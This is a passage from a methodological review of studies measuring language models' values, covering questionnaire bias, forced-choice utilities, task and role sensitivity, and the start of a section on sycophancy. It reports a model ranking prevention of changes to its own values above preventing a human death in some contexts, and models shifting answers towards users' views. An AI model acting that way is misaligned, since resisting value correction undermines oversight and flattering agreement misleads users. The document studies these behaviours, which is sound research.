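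A high alpha shows that the items have something in common, but not what it is. Under the response model above, two recoded items with the same keying have a covariance of $\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2$, and two with opposite keying have $\sigma_\theta^2 - \sigma_b^2$. Bias therefore raises every correlation on an all-forward scale, just as a real trait would, but raises some and lowers others on a balanced scale. In a balanced test of ten items, 25 of the 45 pairs have opposite keying, so if respondents differ only in bias, the average correlation is slightly below zero and alpha is negative.

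The models followed this pattern closely. Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (correlation −0.95). Alpha ranged from 0.85 to 0.96 on instruments with few or no reversed items. On balanced ones, the correlations between items were near zero, and alpha fell to −0.52 on one task. The relationship was much weaker in people, at −0.41, and their answers stayed consistent on balanced scales. Meyer and colleagues repeated the analysis under ten combinations of prompting and answer extraction, and the models' correlation stayed between −0.83 and −0.95. Some of these combinations reversed the whole answer scale, but this does not solve the problem because it treats forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items alike.

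### From personality scales to value questionnaires

Meyer and colleagues tested only personality and risk, so applying their result to values is an inference. That inference is less certain for the most capable models, because the ten proprietary models were less biased than the open ones. Their typical bias matched individual people's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and was about twice as large on openness and extraversion. But ten models are too few for firm conclusions, and among the open models bias declined only weakly with size.

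The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) is vulnerable to this kind of bias. *Understanding How Value Neurons Shape the Generation of Specified Values in LLMs* (2025) reproduces four of the 40 portraits in the long version, including "It is important to her to be rich." Ratings run from 1 to 6, and in all four examples a higher rating raises the score for a value, so a model that tends to pick high numbers will appear to care about wealth, equality, creativity and admiration.

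The standard scoring of the PVQ has a partial remedy, which is to subtract the respondent's average rating over all items. If bias adds the same amount $b$ to every rating, it drops out of the score for value $v$:

$$(\theta_v + b) - (\bar\theta + b) = \theta_v - \bar\theta.$$

A model that answers 4 to everything then scores zero on every value, so the result of Meyer and colleagues does not directly apply to value profiles scored this way. But the subtraction also removes real differences in level. The adjusted scores can show that a model rates security above power, but not that it expresses stronger support for security than another model does. Tests of political or religious attitudes usually report levels, so they still need reversed items, or paired opposites like those of Faulborn and colleagues.

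Subtracting the average does not remove a tendency whose strength depends on what an item is about. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) found evidence of such a tendency in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*. They gave 50 models 45 questionnaires on topics that included personality, emotion, relationships and values, and reduced each questionnaire to one score per model. The first principal component, which is the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between models, accounted for 47.1 per cent of that variation. This figure probably overstates how much the questionnaires have in common, because each questionnaire's score was itself built from the largest common pattern in its items.

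Models at one end of this component more readily endorsed statements about distress, bodily sensations and other inner experiences. When the researchers told the models to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less with one another about items on mental imagery, inner speech and empathy. A score that gave most weight to the items on which disagreement shrank correlated at 0.86 with the component. Three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Items about inner life tended to correlate positively with the component, while items describing socially desirable qualities tended to correlate negatively with it, and the second relationship was stronger. Together, the six properties explained only 22 per cent of the variation in how items correlated with the component.

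This also affects reverse keying. A model trained to sound calm will disagree with "I worry about things" and agree with "I keep my cool". Its answers change direction with the keying, as a calm person's would, so the formula above counts the difference as trait. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge that the trait score would include social desirability. Balanced items protect against a preference for high numbers, but they can't show whether a model would be calm in any other setting.

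### Items that announce what they measure

A uniform bias can't explain all of the structure in models' answers to value questionnaires. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, tested eight open models of 4 to 235 billion parameters on the PVQ and on Big Five questionnaires. The models' ratings depended on the content of the items. On the 40-item PVQ, which of the ten values an item belonged to explained 53 per cent of the variation in a model's ratings, against 23 per cent expected by chance. A model's ranking of the ten values on this version also correlated with its ranking on the 21-item version, at 0.74 on average.

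To see whether these profiles extended beyond questionnaires, Song and colleagues used *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025). It has 104 questions taken from chatbot conversations, a Reddit forum and an advice column, each with five possible responses written by GPT-4o. Han and colleagues had people rate how similar each response was to their own thoughts and fill in the PVQ. They linked a response to a value if its ratings had a correlation of at least 0.3 with people's PVQ scores for that value.

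Song and colleagues did not ask the models for ratings of these responses. They calculated the probability that each model would write each response, and scored each value $v$ in two steps. Within a question $q$, they averaged the logarithms of the probabilities of the responses linked to $v$, which gives $\bar\ell_{vq}$. They then averaged over the $Q_v$ questions that have at least one such response:

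$$G_v = \frac{1}{Q_v}\sum_{q=1}^{Q_v} \bar\ell_{vq}.$$

A value scores high if the model is relatively likely to produce the responses linked to it. The resulting order of the ten values correlated at only 0.31 with their order on the 40-item PVQ. The probabilities of responses linked to the same value were no more alike than those of randomly grouped responses.

Song and colleagues suggest that models answer questionnaire items consistently because the items make their purpose obvious. A Big Five item about having "a forgiving nature", for example, is easy to recognize as a measure of agreeableness. When the researchers asked models whether an item matched a definition, the models recognized PVQ items with an average F1 score of about 0.7, where 1 is perfect, but scored 0.09 on the *Value Portrait* responses. A model that recognizes which value an item measures can rate all the items for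 that value similarly, and can favour the values that its training encouraged, without showing the same priorities in its advice.

The researchers tested this by rewriting the items to be less obvious. For example, "Is talkative" became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the Big Five questionnaire, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent, with a drop in all eight models. On the PVQ it fell from 53 to 43 per cent, with a drop in five of the eight. This is weak evidence about values in either direction, because the rewriting barely hid the values, and the models' recognition score for PVQ items dropped only from 0.70 to 0.63.

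Across four models, instruction training raised the share of variation explained by the value from 42 to 61 per cent on the original PVQ items but left it at about 45 per cent on the rewritten ones. This suggests that training makes answers more consistent mainly where the value is easy to recognize, although four models are too few to be sure.

The probability measure also has problems. The probability of a whole response depends on its length and style as well as its values, and GPT-4o wrote all the candidates. The gap remained when Song and colleagues corrected for length. More seriously, the responses measure values only weakly even in people. When the researchers replaced model probabilities with human similarity ratings, the linked value explained about 8 per cent of the variation, against 2 per cent expected by chance. A measure this noisy would not agree closely with a questionnaire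 even if a model's values were perfectly stable. Still, people's questionnaire answers predicted which responses they identified with, so the two methods should agree somewhat.

### From questionnaire to choice

Choosing between actions is closer to how people ordinarily use a model than rating a stranger's character is. *Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) introduces VALACT-15K, a test built from 3,000 requests for advice on Reddit. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 wrote an action for each of Schwartz's ten values in response to each request, and the researchers arranged these actions into 15,000 questions with four options. Ten leading models answered the questions and the 40-item PVQ. So did 55 Americans, who each saw about 110 of the scenarios. The researchers kept the answers of the 47 who passed enough attention checks.

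The correlation between the value profile from the questionnaire and the profile from the choices was weak for both groups, at 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for the people. With only ten values in a profile, the difference of 0.09 is too small to show that models are less consistent than people.

The correlation may be weak partly because of the options. Experts could identify the action written for a given value 91 per cent of the time, so the options look like expressions of those values, but this does not show that people who hold a value choose them. Han and colleagues had tested whether they do, using texts from two older datasets that annotators had labelled by the value expressed. Only 5 per cent of the texts from one dataset and 10 per cent from the other appealed to people in the way the labels implied. If the same is true of VALACT-15K, choices would correlate weakly with questionnaire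 answers in any respondent, human or model.

When told to pick the action that best fits a named value, four of the models succeeded 89 per cent of the time. They could recognize values in the scenarios as well as in the questionnaire, yet the models' choices still gave a different profile from their ratings. This also limits how much of the difference obvious wording can explain.

Huang and colleagues emphasize how alike the models were. The correlation between any two models' choices was at least 0.99, while between any two people it ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. Part of this difference is sampling error, because each person gave only 107 answers, while most models answered 15,000 questions. On average, 10 per cent of choices go to any one value, and the standard error of that share is about 3 percentage points for a person and a quarter of a point for most models. People also gave the same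 answer to a repeated scenario only 69 per cent of the time. The average human profile correlated at 0.99 with the average model profile, so some actions may have been more sensible than others for people and models alike. For example, an action written to express power may be poor advice in most situations.

### The same situations in three formats

Switching from a questionnaire to a scenario usually changes the topic, the answer format and the scoring at once. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) held the situations fixed to separate some of these changes. They ran 35 configurations of open models, some without instruction training, on 5,144 situations from four existing collections, including *Value Portrait*. Each model rated possible responses one at a time, chose between pairs of responses in both orders, and wrote its own answer. It also completed the 40-item PVQ.

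Ratings predicted choices fairly well. Among the ten configurations that met all the researchers' criteria, the typical one chose the response it had rated higher about 73 per cent of the time, with tied ratings counted as half. The relationship was positive in all 17 configurations for which the researchers could calculate it. Many of the other configurations did not follow the answer format, so these results provide little information about them.

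To compare values as well as answers, Chetvergov and colleagues used other language models to assign Schwartz values to the responses and to the models' own texts. They then ranked the ten values in each format. The typical rank correlations within a model were:

| Formats compared | Configurations | Median rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices, same situations | 17 | 0.73 |
| Choices and free answers, same situations | 23 | 0.50 |
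| Ratings and free answers, same situations | 18 | 0.44 |
| PVQ and free answers | 14 | 0.04 |

Didenko and colleagues cite the last figure as a reason to keep to a single format. It compares the questionnaire with written answers scored by another model, not with choices in scenarios, so the questions, the format and the scoring all change together. The individual correlations ranged from −0.18 to 0.46.

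The scoring alone could lower the correlation considerably. The main scoring method found no value in nearly half of the written answers, and it combined how often a value came up with how favourably the model treated it. Universalism, the concern for equality, tolerance and nature, ranked second on the questionnaire and ninth in the written answers. The method detected it in under 5 per cent of those answers, but the model almost always supported it when it came up. Its low rank probably reflects what the situations were about more than what the models favoured.

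The average profiles that Chetvergov and colleagues publish also allow a rough comparison. When the ten values are ranked by their averages, the questionnaire has a correlation of about 0.42 with the choices, close to the figures from VALACT-15K, and about 0.10 with the ratings of responses. These correlations compare group averages over partly different sets of models, so they indicate only that the questionnaire's correlation with choices is probably above 0.04. Conformity contributes most to the disagreement, because it ranked ninth on the questionnaire but first in the ratings and second in the choices.

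A model's answers can differ by format without contradicting each other. In one situation, GLM-4.7 gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and a support network. In direct comparisons, it preferred a different response regardless of the order of the options. When it wrote its own advice, it suggested seeing a divorce attorney and making a plan. All three could be reasonable advice for the same person, but the format changed which consideration the model put first. Averaging the three value profiles would hide that difference.

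Two other studies cited by Didenko and colleagues are consistent with the questionnaire results. In a study by Shen and colleagues, models' values correlated at roughly 0.1 to 0.3 with their ratings of related actions. A donation task by Kovač and colleagues, discussed later in connection with personas, also produced correlations below 0.3.

### Items validated on people

There is also evidence that models' value profiles are partly reproducible. Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the responses in *Value Portrait*. They averaged the ratings over six prompts, half with the options in reverse order, and subtracted each model's average rating. Most models scored highest on benevolence, security and self-direction and lowest on power, achievement and tradition. The items for each value were also consistent, with alphas from 0.76 for tradition to 0.96 for power. Meyer and colleagues acknowledge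 earlier work on personality that found models' questionnaire scores reliable and related to the text the models later wrote.

The objection already described applies to the high alphas. For each value, Han and colleagues kept only responses that correlated positively with it, so every item is forward-keyed. Reversing the order of the options cancels out a preference for a position in the list, but a model's tendency to give high ratings would still raise the scores on all the items together.

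A substantial minority of the "validated" links between responses and values may also be spurious. With about 46 raters per response, a response unrelated to a value will still show a correlation of +0.3 or more with it about 2 per cent of the time. Testing 520 responses against ten values makes 5,200 comparisons, so chance alone could produce around 110 links. Song and colleagues count 286 in the final set. Spurious links would help to explain why the responses measure values so weakly in people. The other links still carry real information, since the links predicted the ratings of people whose data were not used to establish them.

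Agreement between different sets of items is stronger evidence than any single alpha. On the PVQ, the ten models of Huang and colleagues also put power, achievement and tradition near the bottom and benevolence and self-direction near the top, and their average profile correlated at 0.91 with that of the human participants. Chetvergov and colleagues found that power came last on the questionnaire, in the choices and in the written answers. Power's low rank still depends partly on the method. When Song and colleagues measured the probability of writing a response instead of questionnaire ratings, power rose in the ranking of all eight models.

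## The task and the role the model is given

A model's ratings, choices and written answers can give different value profiles because the formats differ. A stricter test of stability keeps the format fixed and changes the task. For example, the model might choose between the same two options in a standalone question, while writing a news article, or while advising a friend. A model with settled values should make much the same choice each time. The best-known argument that models have settled values rests on forced choices between outcomes, and researchers have since repeated that work while varying the task.

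### Utilities fitted to forced choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, argue that language models have coherent value systems, and that these become more coherent as the models grow. They wrote 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer. The model had to reply "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders and pooled the answers, so the result for a pair is a proportion, such as choosing $x$ over $y$ 76 per cent of the time.

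They then fitted the Thurstonian model introduced earlier to these proportions. The utility of outcome $o$ follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu_o$ and standard deviation $\sigma_o$, and the outcome with the higher utility on a given occasion wins. The chance that $x$ beats $y$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below

$$z = \frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}.$$

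If two outcomes have means of 1 and 0 and both have a standard deviation of 1, the first wins 76 per cent of the time. If the means are 3 and 0, it wins 98 per cent of the time.

The fit can be poor. If a model prefers $x$ to $y$, $y$ to $z$ and $z$ to $x$, no set of means can reproduce all three preferences. Mazeika and colleagues found such cycles in fewer than 1 per cent of the triples they sampled from the largest models, while random choices would produce them in 25 per cent. They also asked open questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60 per cent of the time, so the utilities predict some, but far from all, of their behaviour outside the A-or-B format.

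An exchange rate states how much of one good is worth a given amount of another. To calculate it, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of $N$ units of each good $X$:

$$U_X(N) = a_X \ln N + b_X.$$

They then looked for the quantities at which two goods have equal utility. In the results for GPT-4o, one Japanese life had about the same utility as ten American lives, although the same model's answer to a direct question may be that it has no such preference.

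These rates are sensitive to small changes in utility. If two goods have curves with the same slope $a$, one unit of $X$ is worth $e^{(b_X-b_Y)/a}$ units of $Y$. With a slope of 0.5 and a utility gap $b_X-b_Y$ of 1.15, the rate is ten to one. If the gap narrows to 0.8, the rate falls to five to one, even though the model still prefers the same good.

According to *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026), Mazeika's group found that models' preferences stayed coherent after translation into seven languages, after changes to capitalization, phrasing and option labels, and with unrelated text before the question. None of these changes gave the model a different task.

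### The same choices inside five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues varied the task they gave the model. They tested two Llama 3 models (8 and 70 billion parameters), Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in five deployment contexts: a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay, a script for a video blog, and a "neutral" condition with only the question. They stated the task at the top of the prompt and, after the two options, instructed the model to reason within it. The model could write up to 768 tokens (fragments of text) before it chose A or B. The researchers also ran a version without the reasoning and found the same broad patterns.

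The first experiment by Trhlik and colleagues revisited an audit by Kerche and colleagues, who had asked GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions about places and concluded that it favours the Global North, a group of mostly richer countries. The experiment used 15 countries and six questions. Four questions were matters of taste, such as which country has "better vibes", and two, on democracy and life expectancy, could be compared with factual measures. Each model received 126,000 prompts, covering 105 pairs of countries with 20 repeats and both option orders.

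For every combination of model, question and pair of contexts, they tested whether the context changed which countries won. It did in 37 per cent of the 300 combinations, at a threshold where chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The figure was 40 per cent for matters of taste and 31 per cent for the factual questions. On Llama 3.3 70B, they ran the same test on paraphrases of the prompt and on six temperature settings:

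| What changed | Significant comparisons | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment context | 22 of 60 | 37% |
| Paraphrase | 3 of 30 | 10% |
| Temperature | 8 of 150 | 5% |

Temperature had no more effect than chance would produce. The paraphrase result is less certain because it rests on only 30 comparisons, which give a 95 per cent interval of about 3 to 26 per cent. Context clearly mattered more than paraphrase for this model, but the data can't establish that it mattered almost four times as much.

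These shares also count any detectable change, however small, and more repeats would make smaller changes detectable. But the test can also miss a real reordering, because it adds up shifts over all 105 pairs of countries, and shifts in opposite directions can cancel out. The gap between the average ranks of northern and southern countries measures the size of a change more directly. Across contexts, this gap moved by 1.9 places out of 15 on matters of taste, but by only 0.4 on the factual questions.

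Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive model, with 33 significant comparisons out of 60, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15. Five models are too few to show that sensitivity rises with capability, but the result gives no reason to expect the problem to disappear in more capable models.

### How a ranking can stay stable while its parts move

In the second experiment, Trhlik and colleagues repeated the utility method with 50 outcomes about human life, money, animals, world events, AI gaining resources, and the model's own survival. They fitted a separate set of utilities for each context and compared the resulting rankings. Each model made 122,500 choices, which brought the total for both experiments to over 1.2 million.

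The average rank correlation between two contexts was 0.96, which seems to confirm that the value system is stable, although 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. Each outcome was compared across ten pairs, so it had ten chances to show a significant change, and 21.9 per cent of the individual comparisons were significant.

The formula for the rank correlation explains how both results can be true. If $d_i$ is the number of places that outcome $i$ moves and there are $n$ outcomes, then without ties

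$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

With 50 outcomes, a correlation of 0.96 is compatible with a root-mean-square movement of about four places in the ranking. The large distance between nuclear war and a cure for Alzheimer's disease dominates the calculation. The list includes 14 outcomes about human life, made up of one death averted and one year of life added in each of seven regions. If these 14 were adjacent in the ranking and a new task completely reversed their order, the overall correlation would still be 0.96. A researcher studying whether a model values some people's lives above others' would then get opposite answers from the two rankings, despite the high correlation between them.

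The actual reordering was milder than that. Within the human-life group, the correlation between contexts averaged 0.88, and it was 0.71 between the two most different contexts. Outcomes about human life moved 2.9 places on average, those about animals 3.1, and world events only 1.4. The researchers conclude that the instability is concentrated in human life and self-preservation, the subjects of the most alarming claims in earlier work, but their figures support this only in part. Self-preservation outcomes shifted significantly in 22 per cent of comparisons, the average for all outcomes, while animal outcomes did so in 34 per cent.

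Small shifts can still change an important comparison. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of the seven regions it ranked preventing changes to an AI's own values above preventing one death. It did so for two regions when writing the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

Exchange rates between outcomes changed more across contexts than the outcomes' ranks did. Trhlik and colleagues calculated the exchange rate for each pair of outcomes in each context by dividing one mean utility by the other, then compared the pair's largest rate with its smallest. The median ratio of largest to smallest was 2.47. Medians for individual models ranged from 1.69 for Llama 3.1 8B to 3.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

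The figure of 2.47 compares the two most extreme of five contexts, so it depends on how many contexts the researchers included. Two contexts picked at random typically differed by a factor of 1.55. If the logarithms of the ratios follow a normal distribution, typical differences of that size would put the extremes of five contexts about 2.5 times apart and the extremes of ten about 3.3 times apart. The researchers ran the paraphrase and temperature comparisons only on country preferences, so it is unclear how much rewording alone would change the exchange rates.

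The ratio that Trhlik and colleagues used also differs from Mazeika and colleagues' exchange rate. The ratio depends on the choice of zero point, which Trhlik and colleagues set at the outcome "no change", and it becomes unstable when the utility in the denominator is close to zero. This helps explain why one pair in twenty shifted by a factor of 38 or more. The log-curve method needs no zero point, but it turns differences in utility into exponents, so it could be more or less stable than the ratio. The ten-to-one rate for Japanese and American lives may well change with the task, but the median of 2.47 doesn't show by how much.

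### A prompt with no task

Earlier forced-choice studies mostly used the bare question, on the assumption that it measures the model's preferences before any task influences them. The results of Trhlik and colleagues are hard to reconcile with that assumption. Compared with their average over the five contexts, all five models leaned further towards the Global North under the neutral prompt and further towards the Global South in the video script. An audit that uses only the neutral prompt would therefore overstate how much these models favour the North in the other tasks.

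In the utility experiment, outcomes moved an average of 2.7 places in the ranking between the neutral prompt and the other contexts. The same average was 3.0 for Reddit and about 2.3 for each of the remaining three, so only Reddit differed more from the other contexts than the neutral prompt did. If the neutral prompt captured values common to all the tasks, with each task shifting them in a different direction, it should have differed least.

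The models' written reasoning supports the same conclusion. Under the neutral prompt, the models wrote formal, essay-like reasoning and hedged more than in any other context. They usually reached a verdict in the last third of the text, but in news articles they reached it around the middle.

A prompt that names no audience or purpose still gives clues about both. Two options labelled A and B, with an instruction to choose one, look like a survey or an exam, and the model has learned from many examples of how people answer those. The neutral score is a good measure of how the model answers test questions, but there is no special reason to treat it as the model's real preference, and few people ask a chatbot questions in that form. Averaging over several tasks avoids relying on any one of them, although what the average means depends on which tasks it includes, as a later section explains.

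### Advising, acting, choosing for someone and judging

The task can also give the model a different part in the decision. The 224 scenarios in Didenko and colleagues' GYROval divide equally among four decision roles. The earlier example of the young woman with a place at a distant university shows how they differ. As an adviser, the model tells her what to do. As an agent, it handles her correspondence and has to accept or decline the place. As a proxy, it makes the choice that she has left to it. As a judge, it says whether she was right to go after she has already left. (These versions are invented, and GYROval does not put one situation through all four roles.)

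The researchers count answers at the emancipative end of one axis, which runs from obedience to personal autonomy, and at the secular end of the other, which runs from sacred to secular values. Averaged over both axes and all 20 models, the share of counted answers was:

| Decision role | Share of emancipative or secular answers |
|---|---|
| Agent | 0.573 |
| Proxy | 0.619 |
| Adviser | 0.669 |
| Judge of someone's conduct | 0.797 |

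Models differed widely in how much their answers depended on the role. On the emancipative axis, the gap between a model's highest-scoring and lowest-scoring roles ranged from 7 points for DeepSeek V3.2 to 46 for GigaChat 2 Max, with a median of 35. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Mistral Medium 3.1 had gaps of at most 12 points on both axes. DeepSeek V3.2 had a gap of 36 points on the secular axis, so a model that is steady on one kind of value may not be on another.

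Some of these gaps would appear even if the role had no effect, because each role has its own 28 scenarios per axis and some sets draw more counted answers than others. A model that gave the counted answer to 65 per cent of all possible scenarios, whatever its role, would still show an average gap of about 19 points between its highest and lowest roles. The median gap of 35 points is well above that, but small differences between models in "role sensitivity" mean little.

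Such accidents affect the average over all models less, because it uses 56 scenarios per role. Even in the worst case, where all models agreed on each scenario, random differences between scenarios would produce a gap of 22 points only about one time in twenty. A systematic difference is harder to rule out, because Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the scenarios and may have written milder ones for judging than for acting. Separating the effect of the role from that of the scenario would require using the same situations in all four roles.

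GYROval also has no human baseline. People may accept a stranger's unconventional choice more readily than they would make one on someone else's behalf, in which case the models' pattern would resemble that of people.

### Whether the ranking of models survives

Didenko and colleagues used Kendall's W to measure how closely the rankings of models in different roles agree. Suppose $m$ roles each produce a ranking of $n$ models. Adding up a model's ranks over the roles gives its rank sum $R_i$, and

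$$W = \frac{12S}{m^2(n^3-n)}, \qquad S = \sum_{i=1}^{n}(R_i-\bar R)^2.$$

W is 1 if the order is the same in every role, because the rank sums are then as far apart as possible. It falls to 0 when high ranks in some roles offset low ranks in others, so that the rank sums are equal. The researchers use a version of W that also corrects for ties.

Random rankings give an average W of $1/m$, not 0. For example, if three models finish in the order A, B, C in three roles and C, B, A in the fourth, their rank sums are 6, 8 and 10, so $S$ is 8 and W is 0.25. That is exactly the average for four random rankings, even though three of the four agree perfectly. The average rank correlation between pairs of roles is easier to interpret because it is zero by chance:

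$$\bar\rho = \frac{mW-1}{m-1}.$$

For the four roles in GYROval, W was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the secular axis. Random rankings of 20 models give a W above 0.37 only 5 per cent of the time, so the agreement on both axes is unlikely to be due to chance. The average correlations between roles are 0.65 and a modest 0.35.

Agreement between roles could not be perfect, because each role has its own scenarios. Didenko and colleagues estimated how much agreement to expect from models with a stable order by repeatedly exchanging comparable scenarios between roles and recalculating the correlation. They did the same for the seven themes. For language and temperature, 11 models answered the same scenarios twice, so the correlation could reach 1.

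| What varied | Emancipative axis | Ceiling | Secular axis | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision role | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| Theme | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| English or Russian | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Temperature | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Relative to the ceiling, role changed the order of models more than anything else did. The correlations across roles were lower than nearly all of those from the exchanged scenarios, so random differences between scenarios do not explain all of the change. The data support the conclusion that the order is more stable across roles than chance would produce, but less stable than it would be if roles had no effect. The researchers emphasize that the order persists across roles, which is a stronger claim.

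Most of the models with stable ranks were at the top or bottom of the table. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept its place at the top, and GPT-5 and Sonar Pro stayed in the bottom quarter on the emancipative axis. Didenko and colleagues report that models in the middle moved by 9 to 14 places out of 20. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, for example, ranked 4th in one role and 18th in another on the secular axis. T-lite, mentioned earlier, moved even further, by 15 places. A claim that one mid-table model is more secular than another therefore needs to specify the role.

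Two features of the test probably make the rankings look more stable than they are. The options always appear in the same order, so a model that favours option 2 gets a higher score in every role, and this raises the agreement between roles just as a stable value would. Didenko and colleagues report that a pilot study found no substantial order effect, but they have no record of the effect's size or of which models the pilot covered. Also, two models in the panel, Alice AI LLM and YandexGPT, gave identical answers throughout, so the panel effectively contains 19 models.

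The study used one wording for each scenario and one prompt template, so it provides no evidence about the effect of rephrasing. Model rankings can depend heavily on the template. Didenko and colleagues cite work by Mizrahi and colleagues in which agreement between the rankings from different templates, measured by Kendall's W, was below 0.55 for 10 of 25 benchmark tasks.

Researchers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar levels of agreement, depending on what they compare them with. In a side experiment by Trhlik and colleagues, nine models wrote texts in the five contexts, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for emotions and personality traits. The average W was 0.66, which the researchers compared with perfect agreement, concluding that no ranking was independent of context. Didenko and colleagues pooled their two axes and got 0.69 for roles. They compared this with chance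 and concluded that the ranking persists.

The models in the writing experiment were also almost tied, with a median difference of 0.3 percentage points, so tiny shifts could reorder them. Overall scores on GYROval ranged from 55 to 84 per cent. A low W can mean either that context changes models a great deal or that they differed little to begin with, and the scores are needed to tell which.

### The topic of the advice

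A model in the same role of adviser can weigh values differently from one subject to the next. *Growth First, Care Second?* (Chen, Choi and colleagues, 2026) uses 5,728 real dilemmas from four Reddit forums, for careers, friendship, advice from men and advice from women. GPT-4o named the main value behind each dilemma's two options, and the researchers grouped these into four broad values: growth, security, achievement and benevolence. GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash then chose between the options. A value's winning rate is how often a model chose it over each of the other three when the two were in direct conflict, averaged over the three.

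Depending on the model, security's winning rate was 6 to 9 points higher in the women's forum than in the careers forum, and growth's was 8 to 10 points lower. Growth, which includes autonomy and new experience, still scored above benevolence, which includes care and commitment, for every model in every forum. Eleven of those 12 differences were statistically significant.

The shifts between forums are weaker evidence of a context effect than the experiments on writing tasks, because the forums differ in their dilemmas as well as their topics. Stability most often conflicts with growth in the careers forum, while security most often conflicts with respect or connection in the women's forum. The winning rate corrects for part of this difference by giving each rival value equal weight, but it can't correct for differences in what is at stake. Choosing security may mean keeping a dull job in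 one dilemma and leaving a frightening partner in another, and an adviser with fixed priorities could reasonably recommend security only in the second. Chen and colleagues also made 72 comparisons across combinations of forum, value and model, of which 12 were significant, while chance would produce three or four.

Topic also mattered in GYROval. The share of emancipative or secular answers ranged from 0.549 in scientific settings and 0.578 at work to 0.756 in family matters, a spread almost as wide as the one between roles. In the Reddit dilemmas, by contrast, growth and autonomy did better in career advice than in the women's forum. These results don't contradict each other, because the two studies define their values differently, but they are evidence against any simple rule that work makes models more conservative.

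### Different dispositions or different guesses

Trhlik and colleagues favour an explanation based on training data. Models learn from Reddit posts, newspapers and essays whose authors hold different values. On this account, a model learns several dispositions, and a task brings out the one associated with similar text. Later training as an assistant would then change the style of the answers more than the underlying dispositions. The researchers note that context had similar effects on models from three countries and with different internal designs, which suggests that the cause lies in training data the models share.

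The model may instead have one set of priorities but infer different requirements for each task. A user who wants a Reddit post may want a provocative answer, and one who wants a school essay may want an answer that a teacher would approve. A human ghostwriter would adjust in the same way without changing their own views. This explanation is consistent with the similarity between models, because models trained on similar text would make similar inferences about what a Reddit post should sound like. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment does not distinguish between the two explanations.

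Trhlik and colleagues argue that a deployment context differs from a persona because a task does not change who the model is supposed to be. But the video script is in the first person, so the model has to write as the user who will deliver it. Some of the shift in that context may therefore come from the model taking on a persona.

Another possible explanation is that the same principle calls for different answers when a model judges a decision and when it makes one. Someone who believes that people should run their own lives can defend a stranger's decision to leave home and still hesitate to make that decision for her. GYROval would score the defence as emancipative and the hesitation as obedient. Part of the gap between judging and acting could therefore come from caution about acting for others. Whatever the reason for the gap, Didenko and colleagues are right that a model's answers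 as an adviser are poor evidence of what it will do as an agent.

Researchers could test these explanations by asking for a Reddit post but telling the model that its choice should reflect its own judgement, not the readers' taste. If the model is guessing what the user wants, this instruction should bring its answers closer to those it gives in other tasks. If the task brings out a different disposition, the instruction should make less difference. Researchers could also ask the model, in a separate conversation, which option a typical Reddit user would expect, and check whether its choices in the Reddit task shift towards that option. Neither test would be conclusive, since a model might not follow the instruction, or might predict Reddit users well because it has learned their dispositions.

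## The views the user states or reveals

A request for a Reddit post gives a model clues about its readers. Many prompts also contain clues about the person asking, and models tend to move their answers towards the view that this person holds or probably holds. Researchers call this sycophancy. Suppose someone wants to know whether a city should cap rents. At least four kinds of user cue could come with the question:

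- A stated opinion: "Landlords have had it too good for too long. Should the city cap rents?"
- A stated identity: "I'm a conservative. Should the city cap rents?"
- A slanted question: "Should the city stop landlords from gouging tenants?"
- Stored memory: the user types only the plain question, but the chatbot has kept a note of an earlier chat about canvassing for a left-wing party.

### How a cue reaches the answer

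A model's answer depends on the whole prompt, so anything the prompt reveals about the user can change it, including stored notes that memory software adds. If the user states an opinion, the model has their view directly, but if they reveal only an identity, the model has to link it to the views that such people usually hold.

Training may strengthen the effect. Developers often have people compare a model's answers, then train it to produce the kind those people prefer. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, rewards agreement if people prefer answers that agree with them. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models often repeated the user's preferred answer, and found evidence that such training could increase this tendency. Sharma and colleagues showed in 2023 that AI assistants also adapt their free-form answers to the user's views. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs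 and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, cite both as background to more recent work on political questions.

Researchers still use the test by Perez and colleagues, in which a short profile of the user comes before a multiple-choice question. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) draws on 300 of its political questions, with 159 liberal and 141 conservative profiles, and counts an answer as sycophantic if it matches the user's view. A model that always gave the liberal answer would match 53 per cent of these users without reacting to any of them. With equal numbers of liberal and conservative users, the match rate is

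$$M = \frac{p_L + (1-p_C)}{2} = \frac12 + \frac{p_L - p_C}{2},$$

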